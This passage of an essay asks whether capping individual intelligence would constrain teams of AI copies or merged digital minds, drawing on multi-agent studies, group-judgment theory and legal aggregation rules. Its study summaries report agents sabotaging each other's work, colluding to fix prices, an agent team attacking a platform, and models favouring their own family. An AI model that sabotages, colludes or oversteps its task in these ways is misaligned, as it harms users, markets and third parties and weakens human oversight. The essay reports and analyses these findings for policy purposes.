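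Extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45 per cent right. If the same were true of digital persons, teamwork would help experts least with routine work in their own field and most with problems that an expert working alone usually failed to solve, which are the problems a security law would be meant to address. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. The model did better at choosing between designs, picking the best one for 87 per cent of the cases that Kim and colleagues held back to test it.

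Digital persons might avoid much of this loss, since hiring a second engineer does not reduce the first one's capacity to think. Kim and colleagues' comparison is more like a choice between ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed, which would need about the same hardware. For planning, at least, their results suggest that an employer should choose the fast copy. A speed cap would rule out that choice, so the employer would have to use the team.

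### Sharing discoveries along the way

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of AI agents with the best result from an equal number of agents working separately. Each agent had the same budget in both cases, so the comparison isolates what communication adds.

The agents in a team were identical and had no leader. They recorded findings and failures in a shared log, and each claimed a different approach at the start. Agents were supposed to adopt another agent's approach only if its results were clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of their own.

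One set of tests used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar grid games in which players have to work out the controls, rules and goal for themselves. Teams of three agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 4.6 per cent of their attempts across 25 games, about the same as the best of 13 separate agents. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent, which took 33 separate agents to match. Communication therefore helped the larger team more, although Park and colleagues warn that the returns may diminish beyond five agents.

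Teams of five completed only four of the 25 games. In one of these, LP85, single agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams succeeded 65 per cent of the time. The teams did more than save time or make extra guesses. A single agent may have had a small chance of success, since an agent with a 4 per cent chance would fail 64 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. But if five such agents worked separately, at least one would succeed in only about 18 per cent of attempts. Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times as many moves, to match the team's total, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10 per cent.

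This is good evidence that copies of one mind can together solve problems that the mind could not reliably solve alone. But individual ability also matters a great deal. Park and colleagues note that newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, succeed easily at these games, while the teams of five still failed at most of them. A cap that kept everyone at the level of the older model would have prevented most of this progress unless much larger teams could make up the difference.

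Communication also helped with longer research problems. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. Park and colleagues gave 60 single agents and 20 teams of three agents three hours each, so the single agents and the teams had the same total working time. The best team's program filled an average of 94.5 per cent of the rectangle, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best single agent and 89.4 per cent for the previous record.

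Members of the winning team built on one another's work, according to the team's log. One agent suggested putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow to gain much from the idea. A second agent rebuilt the method from that description, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try each piece in every orientation. A third improved it by also counting contact with the walls of the box. The strongest single agent had also explored the original idea, but got less out of it in the time available.

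In another problem, agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4 per cent accurate. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The smallest version made by a human is 2,461 bytes, and the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160. Pooling took agents from worse than the human record to better than it, the kind of jump that a ceiling set at the level of the best human expert should prevent.

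### Why the two studies found different results

The size of the budget explains part of the difference. When Park and colleagues split one agent's usual number of moves equally among a team of five, the team did worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues had also divided their budgets this way. Even with generous budgets, Park and colleagues' teams started slowly. In the digit problem, agents working separately were ahead for about the first hour.

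The type of task matters too. Park and colleagues use a simple model of a problem that takes m discoveries in a row. If Xᵢⱼ is the time that agent i would need for discovery j, and minᵢ means the lowest value for any agent, then:

time for separate agents = minᵢ (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

time for a team that shares = minᵢ Xᵢ₁ + minᵢ Xᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ Xᵢₘ

Suppose one agent would need 2, 9 and 4 days to make three discoveries, and another would need 8, 1 and 5. If they worked separately, the faster agent would take 14 days to make all three. If they shared each discovery, they would need only 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 days.

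The advantage of sharing discoveries grows with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 discoveries, each of which takes an agent ten days on average, and that an agent's chance of success is the same each day, however long it has been searching. The chance that any of ten separate agents would finish within 80 days is about 1 in 400. Ten agents that shared their discoveries would finish in 20 days on average, and almost certainly within 80. One agent working alone would take about 200 days on average. So a team can seem to have done something no single agent could do, when it has only done it faster. That speed may still be a security problem, because a rival or regulator might not have 200 days to respond.

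For pooling to work, agents have to know when they have made a discovery worth sharing. In the games, they could see when they had completed a level, and in the packing and digit problems they received a score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line, they had no reliable way to measure partial progress. Teams of two got 60.7 per cent of these tasks right, slightly less than the 62.4 per cent for two separate agents when success by either one counted. Groups of humans also did best when members could show that an answer was correct, so being able to recognise a good result seems to be a general condition for pooling to work well.

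The agents also have to search in different ways. If ten copies thought so alike that they made only two distinct searches, the average time in the example would rise from 20 days to 100. Park and colleagues made their agents claim different approaches to avoid this, and a team of digital persons would probably need a similar rule.

### What an extra agent costs

A cap on individuals would be easier to get round if teams were cheap to run. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building 50 web applications. In each team, a lead agent could give parts of the work to up to five others at once. The company tested two models, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

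| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost of team compared with one agent | Minutes, one agent and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times | 12.4 and 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 times | 38.4 and 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times | 20.3 and 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 times | 74.7 and 174.1 |

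Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Running a single agent at higher effort improved that model's score even more, but cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took about three times as long. Claude's teams were slower than its single agents, partly because the lead waited for one group of agents to finish before starting the next. Much of the extra cost came from each agent rereading the specification and its own earlier work, which a digital person who remembered them would not need to do.

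Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found similarly modest gains when agents built whole programs from a specification. Teams' test pass rates were 1 to 5 percentage points higher than single agents', at up to 3.8 times the cost. Teams gained more on hard tasks, but much of that gain came from checking their work. A single agent achieved most of the same gain for far less money when one added sentence told it to examine a working version of the program first. The teams' gain also shrank with a newer model that checked its own work more often.

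Teams may therefore help partly by correcting agents' bad habits. Zhang also found that a single agent made faster early progress if it periodically started a new session with an empty conversation. This is a little like Shulman's suggestion of replacing a tired worker with a rested copy, and it takes only one worker at a time. If digital persons already checked their work and took proper breaks, they might gain less from a team than today's agents do.

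In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. The coding experiments support his view for ordinary work that one agent can already do fairly well. Park and colleagues' results suggest more caution in applying it to hard problems with many steps, where a small team did much more than the same number of agents working separately.

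### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but computers could not check it until someone had rewritten every step in a formal language. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete formal version, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. Lance Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a later team of 1,000 agents that finished the same task in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time. Its proof was a seventh as long, and the agents produced a third as much text while writing it.

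It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from having more agents, because the second team also used a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, which outlined the route, and 47 results from the first proof. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, one agent would have needed more than three years to put in the same number of hours. Pooling clearly made the work much faster, but comparing two teams cannot show whether one agent would have finished given enough time.

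How the agents organised their work mattered as well as their numbers. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others, so any agent could find a piece ready to prove. The team of 1,000 instead used a shared database, and one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. Lean, the formal language, checked each proof automatically, so the agents could build on one another's results without needing to trust one another's judgment.

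Wiles and other mathematicians had already supplied the main ideas for this proof. Park and colleagues mention two cases in which groups of agents produced new results. OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents running at the same time produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Anthropic's agents found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, after two of them arrived at the key idea in an exchange. Large teams of copies can evidently do original work, though these cases are not controlled comparisons with a single agent.

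A bug hunt in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is closer to the harm that a security law might try to prevent. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discussed their work on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws and produced 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models write. Agents working separately, each assigned to a different part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

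The team was freer to choose where to look, and about half of the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had not searched. In areas both covered, the two groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Each group found flaws that the other missed, and they had only 12 in common. Coordination seems to have helped the agents choose targets, build tools and specialise, but there is little sign that it made them better at finding a flaw in a given piece of code. A government worried about cyberattacks would still have to deal with 266 flaws.

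### Copies that have the same idea

Anthropic found that copies could cause problems even when they were trying to help. When 30 agents began building a computer game together, 18 of them created separate branches of the code with the same name. In another experiment, agents could make anything they thought was impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Similar failures occurred even though the agents could have told one another what they were doing.

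Besides making the same mistakes, copies may get in one another's way. In one run, agents sharing a computer system each tried to get their jobs in first by sending requests many times a second. They sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A company of identical digital persons could cause similar congestion if they all decided to buy the same shares or use the same equipment.

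Agents may also fail to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents knew supported the wrong option, but each agent also had its own facts that supported the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups make the same mistake because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

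This failure matters for a cap on individuals because the groups had the knowledge they needed and still did worse than one well-informed member could have done. But the weakness might disappear if digital persons could share memories directly, since they would no longer have to decide which facts to mention. Making them communicate in words would therefore slow them down and also preserve a common failing of committees.

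Similarity made the agents very good at cooperating to fix prices. Anthropic put between three and eight of them in charge of rival shops, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A society that capped neither individuals nor groups would rely partly on competition to restrain them, and competition may be weak if the competitors all think alike.

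### Same model, different orders

Copies of a model do not always side with one another. Anthropic had three agents running the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. They locked accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

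More recent models were better at making peace. In 98 per cent of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, sometimes after one had locked the others out. In most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. Agents still started fights with each other when they were all running the same model.

These conflicts fit Hanson's view that copies may come to want different things when their circumstances differ. They are weaker evidence against Shulman, because his superorganisms consist of people who have agreed to put a common cause first, whereas the agents had no such agreement and followed conflicting instructions. Digital persons would also recognise a copy of themselves, and might ask her for an explanation before sabotaging her work. The conflicts show that identical minds do not automatically form a united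 group, though it may still be possible to unite them.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied milder conflicts, in which several people used the same limited resource. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved sharing a computing budget, getting software changes approved before a deadline, booking urgent medical appointments, and arranging group meals or travel. The teams did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings.

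The gap was large when researchers shared a computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message one another and 7 per cent if they could not. Larger teams also left more members idle. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

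The single agent also had everyone's information in one place, so shared aims may not fully explain the difference. The medical bookings help to separate the two effects. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running GPT-5.6 Sol booked urgent patients in time and found new appointments for the patients they displaced in 57 per cent of cases, against 93 per cent for the single agent. When all the facts arrived in one call, the figures were 93 per cent for the teams and 97 per cent for the single agent. The agents in the teams still served different patients, so most of the earlier gap came from scattered information and not from conflicting aims. For Claude Opus 5, however, having all the facts in one call hardly helped the team.

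Some group bookings failed because the agent placing the order had not read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed to respect a user's request. With Claude Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded on an ordinary second attempt, and 73 per cent succeeded when the system blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, a change that did not require any agent to care more about the others.

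Knowing the group's priorities could also make up for the disadvantage of agents serving different users. When four agents competed to get software changes approved before a release, they achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible result, compared with more than 90 per cent for one agent acting for everyone. Paliskara and colleagues then told them the release manager's order of priority and added a lead who announced which change to drop. This raised the team's result to 97 per cent, though they tested it only a few times. Claude Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without the lead, even though each still served its own user.

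This supports Hanson's argument that rules and institutions can secure many of the gains from cooperation without deeply shared values. An organisation can publish an order of priority much more easily than it can assemble a workforce willing to die for the same cause. But these agents accepted the priorities they received, and nobody gave them a strong reason to argue about the order or cheat. Digital persons with their own careers and savings might do either.

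A common aim can also make a group more dangerous, because agents that work well together may do more harm if the goal is bad or they pursue it by bad means. Anthropic set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team, with agents in different roles working towards a shared goal. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's, but less ethical. Paliskara and colleagues also point to the agents that shared the goal of solving a security task and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

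Some agents may be more willing to cooperate with their own kind. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models behaved as though they cared about the welfare of other AI systems. Two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more concern for models from their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues cannot tell whether this concern reflects real care for another's welfare, but they warn that it could help badly behaved agents work together. A digital person might feel a much stronger bond with her copies, especially if they had all started out committed to the same cause.

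## When several minds count as one

A cap on individual intelligence limits the combined ability of a team of copies only if the law counts the team as one person, however closely its members cooperate. Courts can usually count biological humans by counting bodies, but digital persons could share a computer, link their memories or divide themselves in two. A law that capped individuals would therefore need a rule for counting them.

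A well-organised group may already count as a kind of individual. According to the essay *Collective Wisdom*, a random crowd of pedestrians is not an agent because it has no way of forming a joint judgment, such as the voting procedure or deliberation rules of a court or an expert panel.

### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose a three-member medical board has to decide whether to approve a drug. The members agree that they should approve it only if it works and is safe.

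| | p: it works | q: it is safe | p and q: approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board's majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent. For example, most members might think a drug works and most might think it is safe, while most deny that it is both.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts where several judges rule on the same case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and prove that it is not peculiar to majority voting. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

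- It works for every combination of views that the members could rationally hold.
- It gives every member's views the same weight.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at who accepts that proposition.
- Its results take a side on every proposition, never contradict each other and include whatever follows from them.

A group that wants coherent views therefore has to give something up. The board could let one member decide, or it could prevent contradictions by accepting a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, where k is the number of propositions. With three propositions, more than two-thirds must agree, so a board of three would have to be unanimous, and this board would not decide any of the three.

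A more practical solution is to vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows. The board would then approve the drug, although two of its three members think it should not. This method can even lead a group to adopt a plan that every member opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether they can afford the loss. Each employee says no to a different question and so opposes the sacrifice, but each question gets two yes votes, so the group gives up the pay rise.

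This example shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views on the same question. A regulator who asked each board member whether to approve the drug would predict the wrong decision. But the example does not show that the board has a mind of its own in any deeper sense. The decision follows from the members' votes on p and q and a rule for combining them, so the board need not be conscious or understand anything that its members do not.

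A group that overrules its members may still be more reliable than they are. Suppose the drug is safe and effective, and each member independently judges each point correctly 80 per cent of the time. One member would approve it 64 per cent of the time, a majority vote on approval 70 per cent, and separate votes on safety and effectiveness about 80 per cent. If the drug were effective but unsafe, separate votes would correctly reject it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a majority vote on approval and 84 per cent for one member. So the board can pass the best-member test, but it does so through ordinary pooling of its members' judgments.

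The dilemma would hardly arise for fresh copies of one person, because they would all vote the same way. That would also make them the easiest group to predict from an interview with one member. The group's views would begin to differ from its members' only as different experiences drew the copies apart. The dilemma can also disappear when members disagree in an orderly way. If an odd number of members can line up so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, majority voting gives the views of the person in the middle.

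If the law counted every group with coherent judgments as an individual, the ceiling on individuals would also apply to hospitals, courts and companies. Anyone who wants to cap only individuals needs a stricter test, and the obvious candidate is how closely the members' minds are connected.

### Linking two brains

The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut it, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest that connecting two people's brains in the same way would merge their minds into one, with access to what both brains knew, and that cutting the connection would produce two minds again.

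The split-brain comparison is imperfect, because the size of one connection does not reliably indicate how many minds there are. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a split-brain child whose right hemisphere wanted to be a racing driver while the left wanted to be a draughtsman. But people born without a corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, have relatively few problems because their brains learn to use other pathways.

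Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two brains would take at least millions of connections. The implants they describe had far fewer. One patient controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants use about 20 to restore enough hearing for everyday speech. Sotala and Valpola also think a direct link would leave the merged mind with a single focus of attention, which would waste much of the advantage of having two brains.

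Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that a person would learn to use as if it had always been there. Two people could then connect their exocortices and share memories while each kept a separate train of thought. Learning to use an exocortex would probably take months or years, because the brain and the exocortex would each have to adapt to the other's signals. The proposal also assumes that all parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, process information in much the same way. Some evidence for this comes from young animals in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area, which then began to represent what the animals saw. Sotala and Valpola admit that they pass over many practical details, and nobody has built an exocortex.

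Digital persons could be joined without surgery. If one computer emulated both Albert's brain and Bob's, a connection between one of Albert's neurons and one of Bob's might be no different from a connection between two of Albert's. Engineers could add such connections a few at a time, so there might be no moment at which Albert and Bob clearly became one person.

A light link between two minds might only help a teacher explain something to a student. A stronger one could copy memories from one person to the other. An economist linked more closely to a physicist might notice a similarity between their subjects that neither could have seen alone. They might miss it if they communicated only in words, because neither would have known to ask about it. Such insights could put the pair above an intelligence cap that each stays within separately.

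Merging could also prevent members of a group from leaving the work to others, because they would all want the same things. Not every merger would last, however. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote their cause and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might want to separate, and it is unknown whether minds could do so safely after being merged for a long time.

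The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are perhaps the nearest real case. Their brains are joined at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Zohny and Savulescu report that each twin can describe what the other's eyes see and can move some of the limbs that the other's brain controls. The twins say they can also talk to each other silently, though nobody appears to have tested this. Even so, it seems natural to regard them as two people. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats foods that Krista dislikes, so they can both taste a food when only one of them likes it.

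Besides the speed of a link, Zohny and Savulescu would consider how long it lasts, whether each person can disconnect at will, whether one needs the other's brain to recall a memory, and whether the two think of themselves as one. The list is sensible for a doctor treating a patient, but a legislator would find it harder to use because two linked people could score high on some factors and low on others.

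### The case for a hivemind

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) classifies technologies for thinking together by how directly they act on the brain and how freely information flows among the participants. A group chat is low on both scales. Software that combines the opinions of thousands of users lets information flow in many directions but does not act directly on anyone's brain. A link between two brains is direct but usually small. Networks in which many brains send and receive signals directly are high on both scales. Lyreskog and colleagues call a direct link weak if the people using it remain separate, and strong if it creates a new joint entity.

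They argue that familiar theories of joint action do not fit these cases, because most require the participants to intend to act together. In one experiment, three monkeys used brain implants to move a marker. Each controlled only two of the marker's three directions of movement, so none could have completed the task alone. They succeeded together without knowing the others existed. Under a law that required a shared intention, they would count as three separate individuals, each pursuing a treat.

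Some philosophers would welcome much closer mergers. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes rational unity, in which people share beliefs, plans and goals, from phenomenological unity, in which they share experiences. Both are matters of degree. A couple or a company can already have a good deal of rational unity, and brain links might one day provide phenomenological unity.

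They think a hivemind could give its members closer intimacy than any two separate people can have. It could also solve problems that are now too hard for individuals, free its members from selfishness, and let them take part in something that outlives them. They present it as one attractive future among several and do not want anyone forced to join.

Danaher and Petersen consider several objections. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that a person has to act as a unit because their conflicting desires share one body, which can carry out only one plan at a time. Tim Christie argued that human morality depends on our being separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen reply that Korsgaard and Christie both accept technology could change these facts. This reply is even stronger for digital persons, who need not have one body each.

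Another objection is that past attempts to put the group before the individual, such as communist regimes, caused enormous suffering. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes were not trying to create a group mind, and that coercion did much of the harm. They also reject the comparison between joining a hivemind and selling oneself into slavery, because a slave still has a self that suffers from the loss of freedom, whereas someone who merges completely does not. They compare complete merger to voluntary euthanasia instead, and recommend trying a milder form of merger first.

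Their argument about selfishness is the least convincing. Lyreskog and colleagues find it unclear how a hivemind would lead to a more impartial morality. Its members might stop favouring themselves over one another but still favour the hivemind over everyone outside it, which is the problem with superorganisms. The argument about intimacy is better, and it points to a drawback of the individual ceiling. Two people near the limit might exceed it by merging, so the law would restrict whom they could merge with as well as how intelligent they could become.

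### Several voices in one mind

Counting is also difficult when a single mind behaves like a group. Evans and colleagues' claim about debates inside AI models rests on experiments in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several models without the same training in reasoning. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective and disagreements.

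DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model. After controlling for length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. Both habits were more common on harder problems. On a chemistry question, the AI judge identified five perspectives in R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. V3 worked through the same question without disagreeing with itself and got it wrong.

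Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversation caused the better answers. In a smaller model, they found a pattern of activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on number puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and made its reasoning more like a conversation. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

When researchers rewarded a small model for accuracy on the same kind of puzzle, it learned to question and contradict itself, but it did not reconcile the opposing views much more often. Another small model learned faster if it first studied examples written as dialogues. After 150 steps of training, it got about 40 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 18 per cent for a version that had studied monologues.

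This is good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model reason, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several minds. The AI judge was fairly good at telling speakers apart in transcripts of human debates, assigning 82 per cent of the words correctly with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. But those debates had several real speakers, so the test cannot show that the voices in a model's reasoning belong to anyone. Habits such as checking answers produced part of the gain from the surprise pattern, though Kim and colleagues estimate that it was less than half. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening an unrelated one. The training experiments used small models and simple tasks. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining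 a group.

A person can hear both sides of an argument in her head without becoming two people. If the law counted each voice as a separate mind, a digital person far above the limit could claim to be five minds, each within it. To enforce an individual limit, the law has to count such a debate as part of one mind's ability, however many voices take part.

### Four ways to count

A usable rule would have to rely on something an inspector could observe. It might use the number of running programs, the bandwidth between minds (how much information they can exchange in a given time), or the memories or aims they share.

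The table applies each rule to three cases. In the first, the 10,000 copies work on one project and talk in ordinary language. In the second, two people share memories through an exocortex. In the third, a person above the ceiling divides herself into two programs to comply with the law. One program plans and the other checks the plans, and they stay in constant contact. Each alone would score below the ceiling.

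| Rule | 10,000 copies | Two people with an exocortex link | One person split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs | 10,000 | Two, or one if a single program runs both | Two |
| Bandwidth | 10,000 | One or two, depending on the threshold | One, unless she slows the link |
| Shared memory | One if old memories count, 10,000 if only new ones do | One if each can recall whatever the other learns | One if both programs use the same memory |
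| Common aims | One while they stay loyal to the project | Two if they want different things | One |

Programs are the easiest thing to count, and for some purposes the right one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If so, a law against cruelty should treat 10,000 suffering copies as 10,000 victims. But a programmer can split one program into two without changing any of its thoughts, so if each program counted as one mind, a digital person could easily avoid the ceiling by being split. A better definition could be based on how information moves through the software, regardless of how the software is arranged.

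That leads to the bandwidth rule, which handles the split person well. If the connection between her two programs is as fast as the one inside her old mind, she still counts as one. Inspectors would have to measure the connection relative to the speed at which the programs run, because two people running at 100 times human speed exchange 100 times as many words per second as two humans in conversation but are no more closely linked. This adjustment is easy to put in a definition.

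Copies who need only a few words to understand each other are a harder case. Copies of one mathematician might convey in a short phrase what would take a page to explain to a stranger. They would be more closely integrated than the amount of information they exchange suggests, and no threshold measured in bits would detect this.

Links can also form chains. Suppose Ada has a fast link to Bea, and Bea has one to Cal, but Ada and Cal have never communicated. If a fast link makes two people one, Ada and Cal must be the same person, because each is the same person as Bea. The law could accept this and count the whole network as one, but a long enough chain might then turn a city into a single person. It could instead require a fast link between every pair, but then Bea would belong to two different persons at once. Moving the threshold would not solve this problem, which arises because being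 the same person carries over from one pair to the next and being closely linked does not.

A rule based on memory has to distinguish old memories from new ones. All 10,000 copies remember the same childhood, but none knows what the others did this morning. Strangers might also come to share old memories, since Sotala and Valpola expect people to copy useful skills from public collections. The law could avoid counting such people as one by requiring that each can recall what another has just learned. But software makes it hard to distinguish remembering from looking something up, so a company whose employees could search one another's notes instantly might begin to qualify as a person.

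The exocortex pair could have one memory and two trains of thought. If one of them used their joint knowledge to plan a crime, the memory rule would require punishing both as a single offender, including the one who had been thinking about something else.

Counting minds as one when they share aims comes closest to capturing what worries people about copies. This rule counts both the loyal team and the split person as one, even if their members communicate slowly. But it also counts a devoted religious order or a political campaign as one, and it may count one person with a badly divided will as two. Members could escape the rule by pretending to disagree. It is unclear how the rule applies to the monkeys, who had no common plan.

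Another test, suggested by Lyreskog and colleagues, is whether anyone could separate the participants again. If nobody could, we may have to treat them as one large individual; otherwise we can hold them accountable separately. Backups complicate this for digital persons, because restoring two people from files saved before they merged would bring them back but delete everything they had learned and become together. The test is more useful for the split person if we reverse it and ask whether her two programs could rejoin. If they could do so at any moment and carry on as before, a court would have good reason to say that she had never really divided.

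The best remedy may be to test her two programs together, with their usual connection switched on. If they exceed the ceiling as a pair and their link is as close as the one inside a single mind, she has not complied. She could respond by slowing the link until the two could only talk, much like two colleagues, but she would then lose the close integration that made her one superior mind. That is a reasonable result for a law aimed at the quality of individual thought.

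Closely linked minds would still have an incentive to count as several persons, because each person gets a vote and an allowance under the ceiling. Making them answer for each other's crimes would give them a reason to hesitate. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of one mind might share some rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible today for what they did years ago. The law could then count them differently for different purposes, such as by giving each copy its own protection from cruelty while making all of them jointly liable for a debt.

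None of these revisions would make a cap on individuals apply to the 10,000 copies as a group. The copies run as separate programs, talk in words and form new memories that the others cannot recall. They also have different experiences and can suffer separately. Only the rule based on aims counts them as one person, and it would also count any sufficiently devoted group as one. A government that wanted to limit what the copies could do together would have to regulate them openly as an organisation, perhaps by adding up their abilities as some laws add up the holdings of affiliated companies.

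## What a limit on organisations would measure, and what it would cost

A limit on organisations needs a quantity that inspectors can measure and a rule for deciding whose quantities to add together. The rule is harder to devise, because an organisation that reaches its limit can hire a contractor, set up a subsidiary or make an informal agreement with an ally. Lawmakers have written rules against such evasion in commodity markets and more recently in AI, but none of these rules limits how capable an organisation may be.

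### Whose holdings to add up

US regulators and exchanges limit how many futures contracts one trader may hold, partly to stop anyone from cornering the market in a commodity such as wheat. A trader could get round the limit by using several accounts, so *Position Limits*, a policy of the large exchange operator CME Group, combines the contracts in every account whose trading a person controls or in which that person owns at least 10 per cent.

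The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, also requires a trader to count the positions of anyone with whom the trader has an "express or implied agreement or understanding". This covers friends who act together, even if they have no stake in each other's accounts. The CFTC revised its policy in 2016 with a rule called *Aggregation of Positions*. Daly and Preiserowicz explain in *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* that the revision extended the idea of control to "substantially identical" trading, so an investor with positions in several funds that follow the same strategy has to add them together.

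Suppose the 10,000 copies each rent their own hardware and take orders from nobody. None owns or controls another, so by those two tests they are 10,000 separate traders. The clause on agreements would cover them if an investigator could prove that they had one, but the agreement may have been one person's decision before she copied herself. The rule on identical trading comes closer to covering them because it is based on behaviour, but it applies to an investor with positions in all the funds, and the copies have no such investor. A group ceiling would have to count the copies together because of their common origin.

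California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, so a company can't avoid this requirement by spreading its income among subsidiaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and that California still has to decide which companies its law should cover.

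SB 53, by contrast, applies only to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model. A company could train a hundred models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, 50 times the threshold in total, and remain outside the law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a bill introduced in December 2026 would lower the threshold to 10²⁵. The law would then cover that company, but not one that used 10²⁵ operations or fewer for each model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies its threshold to each model, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

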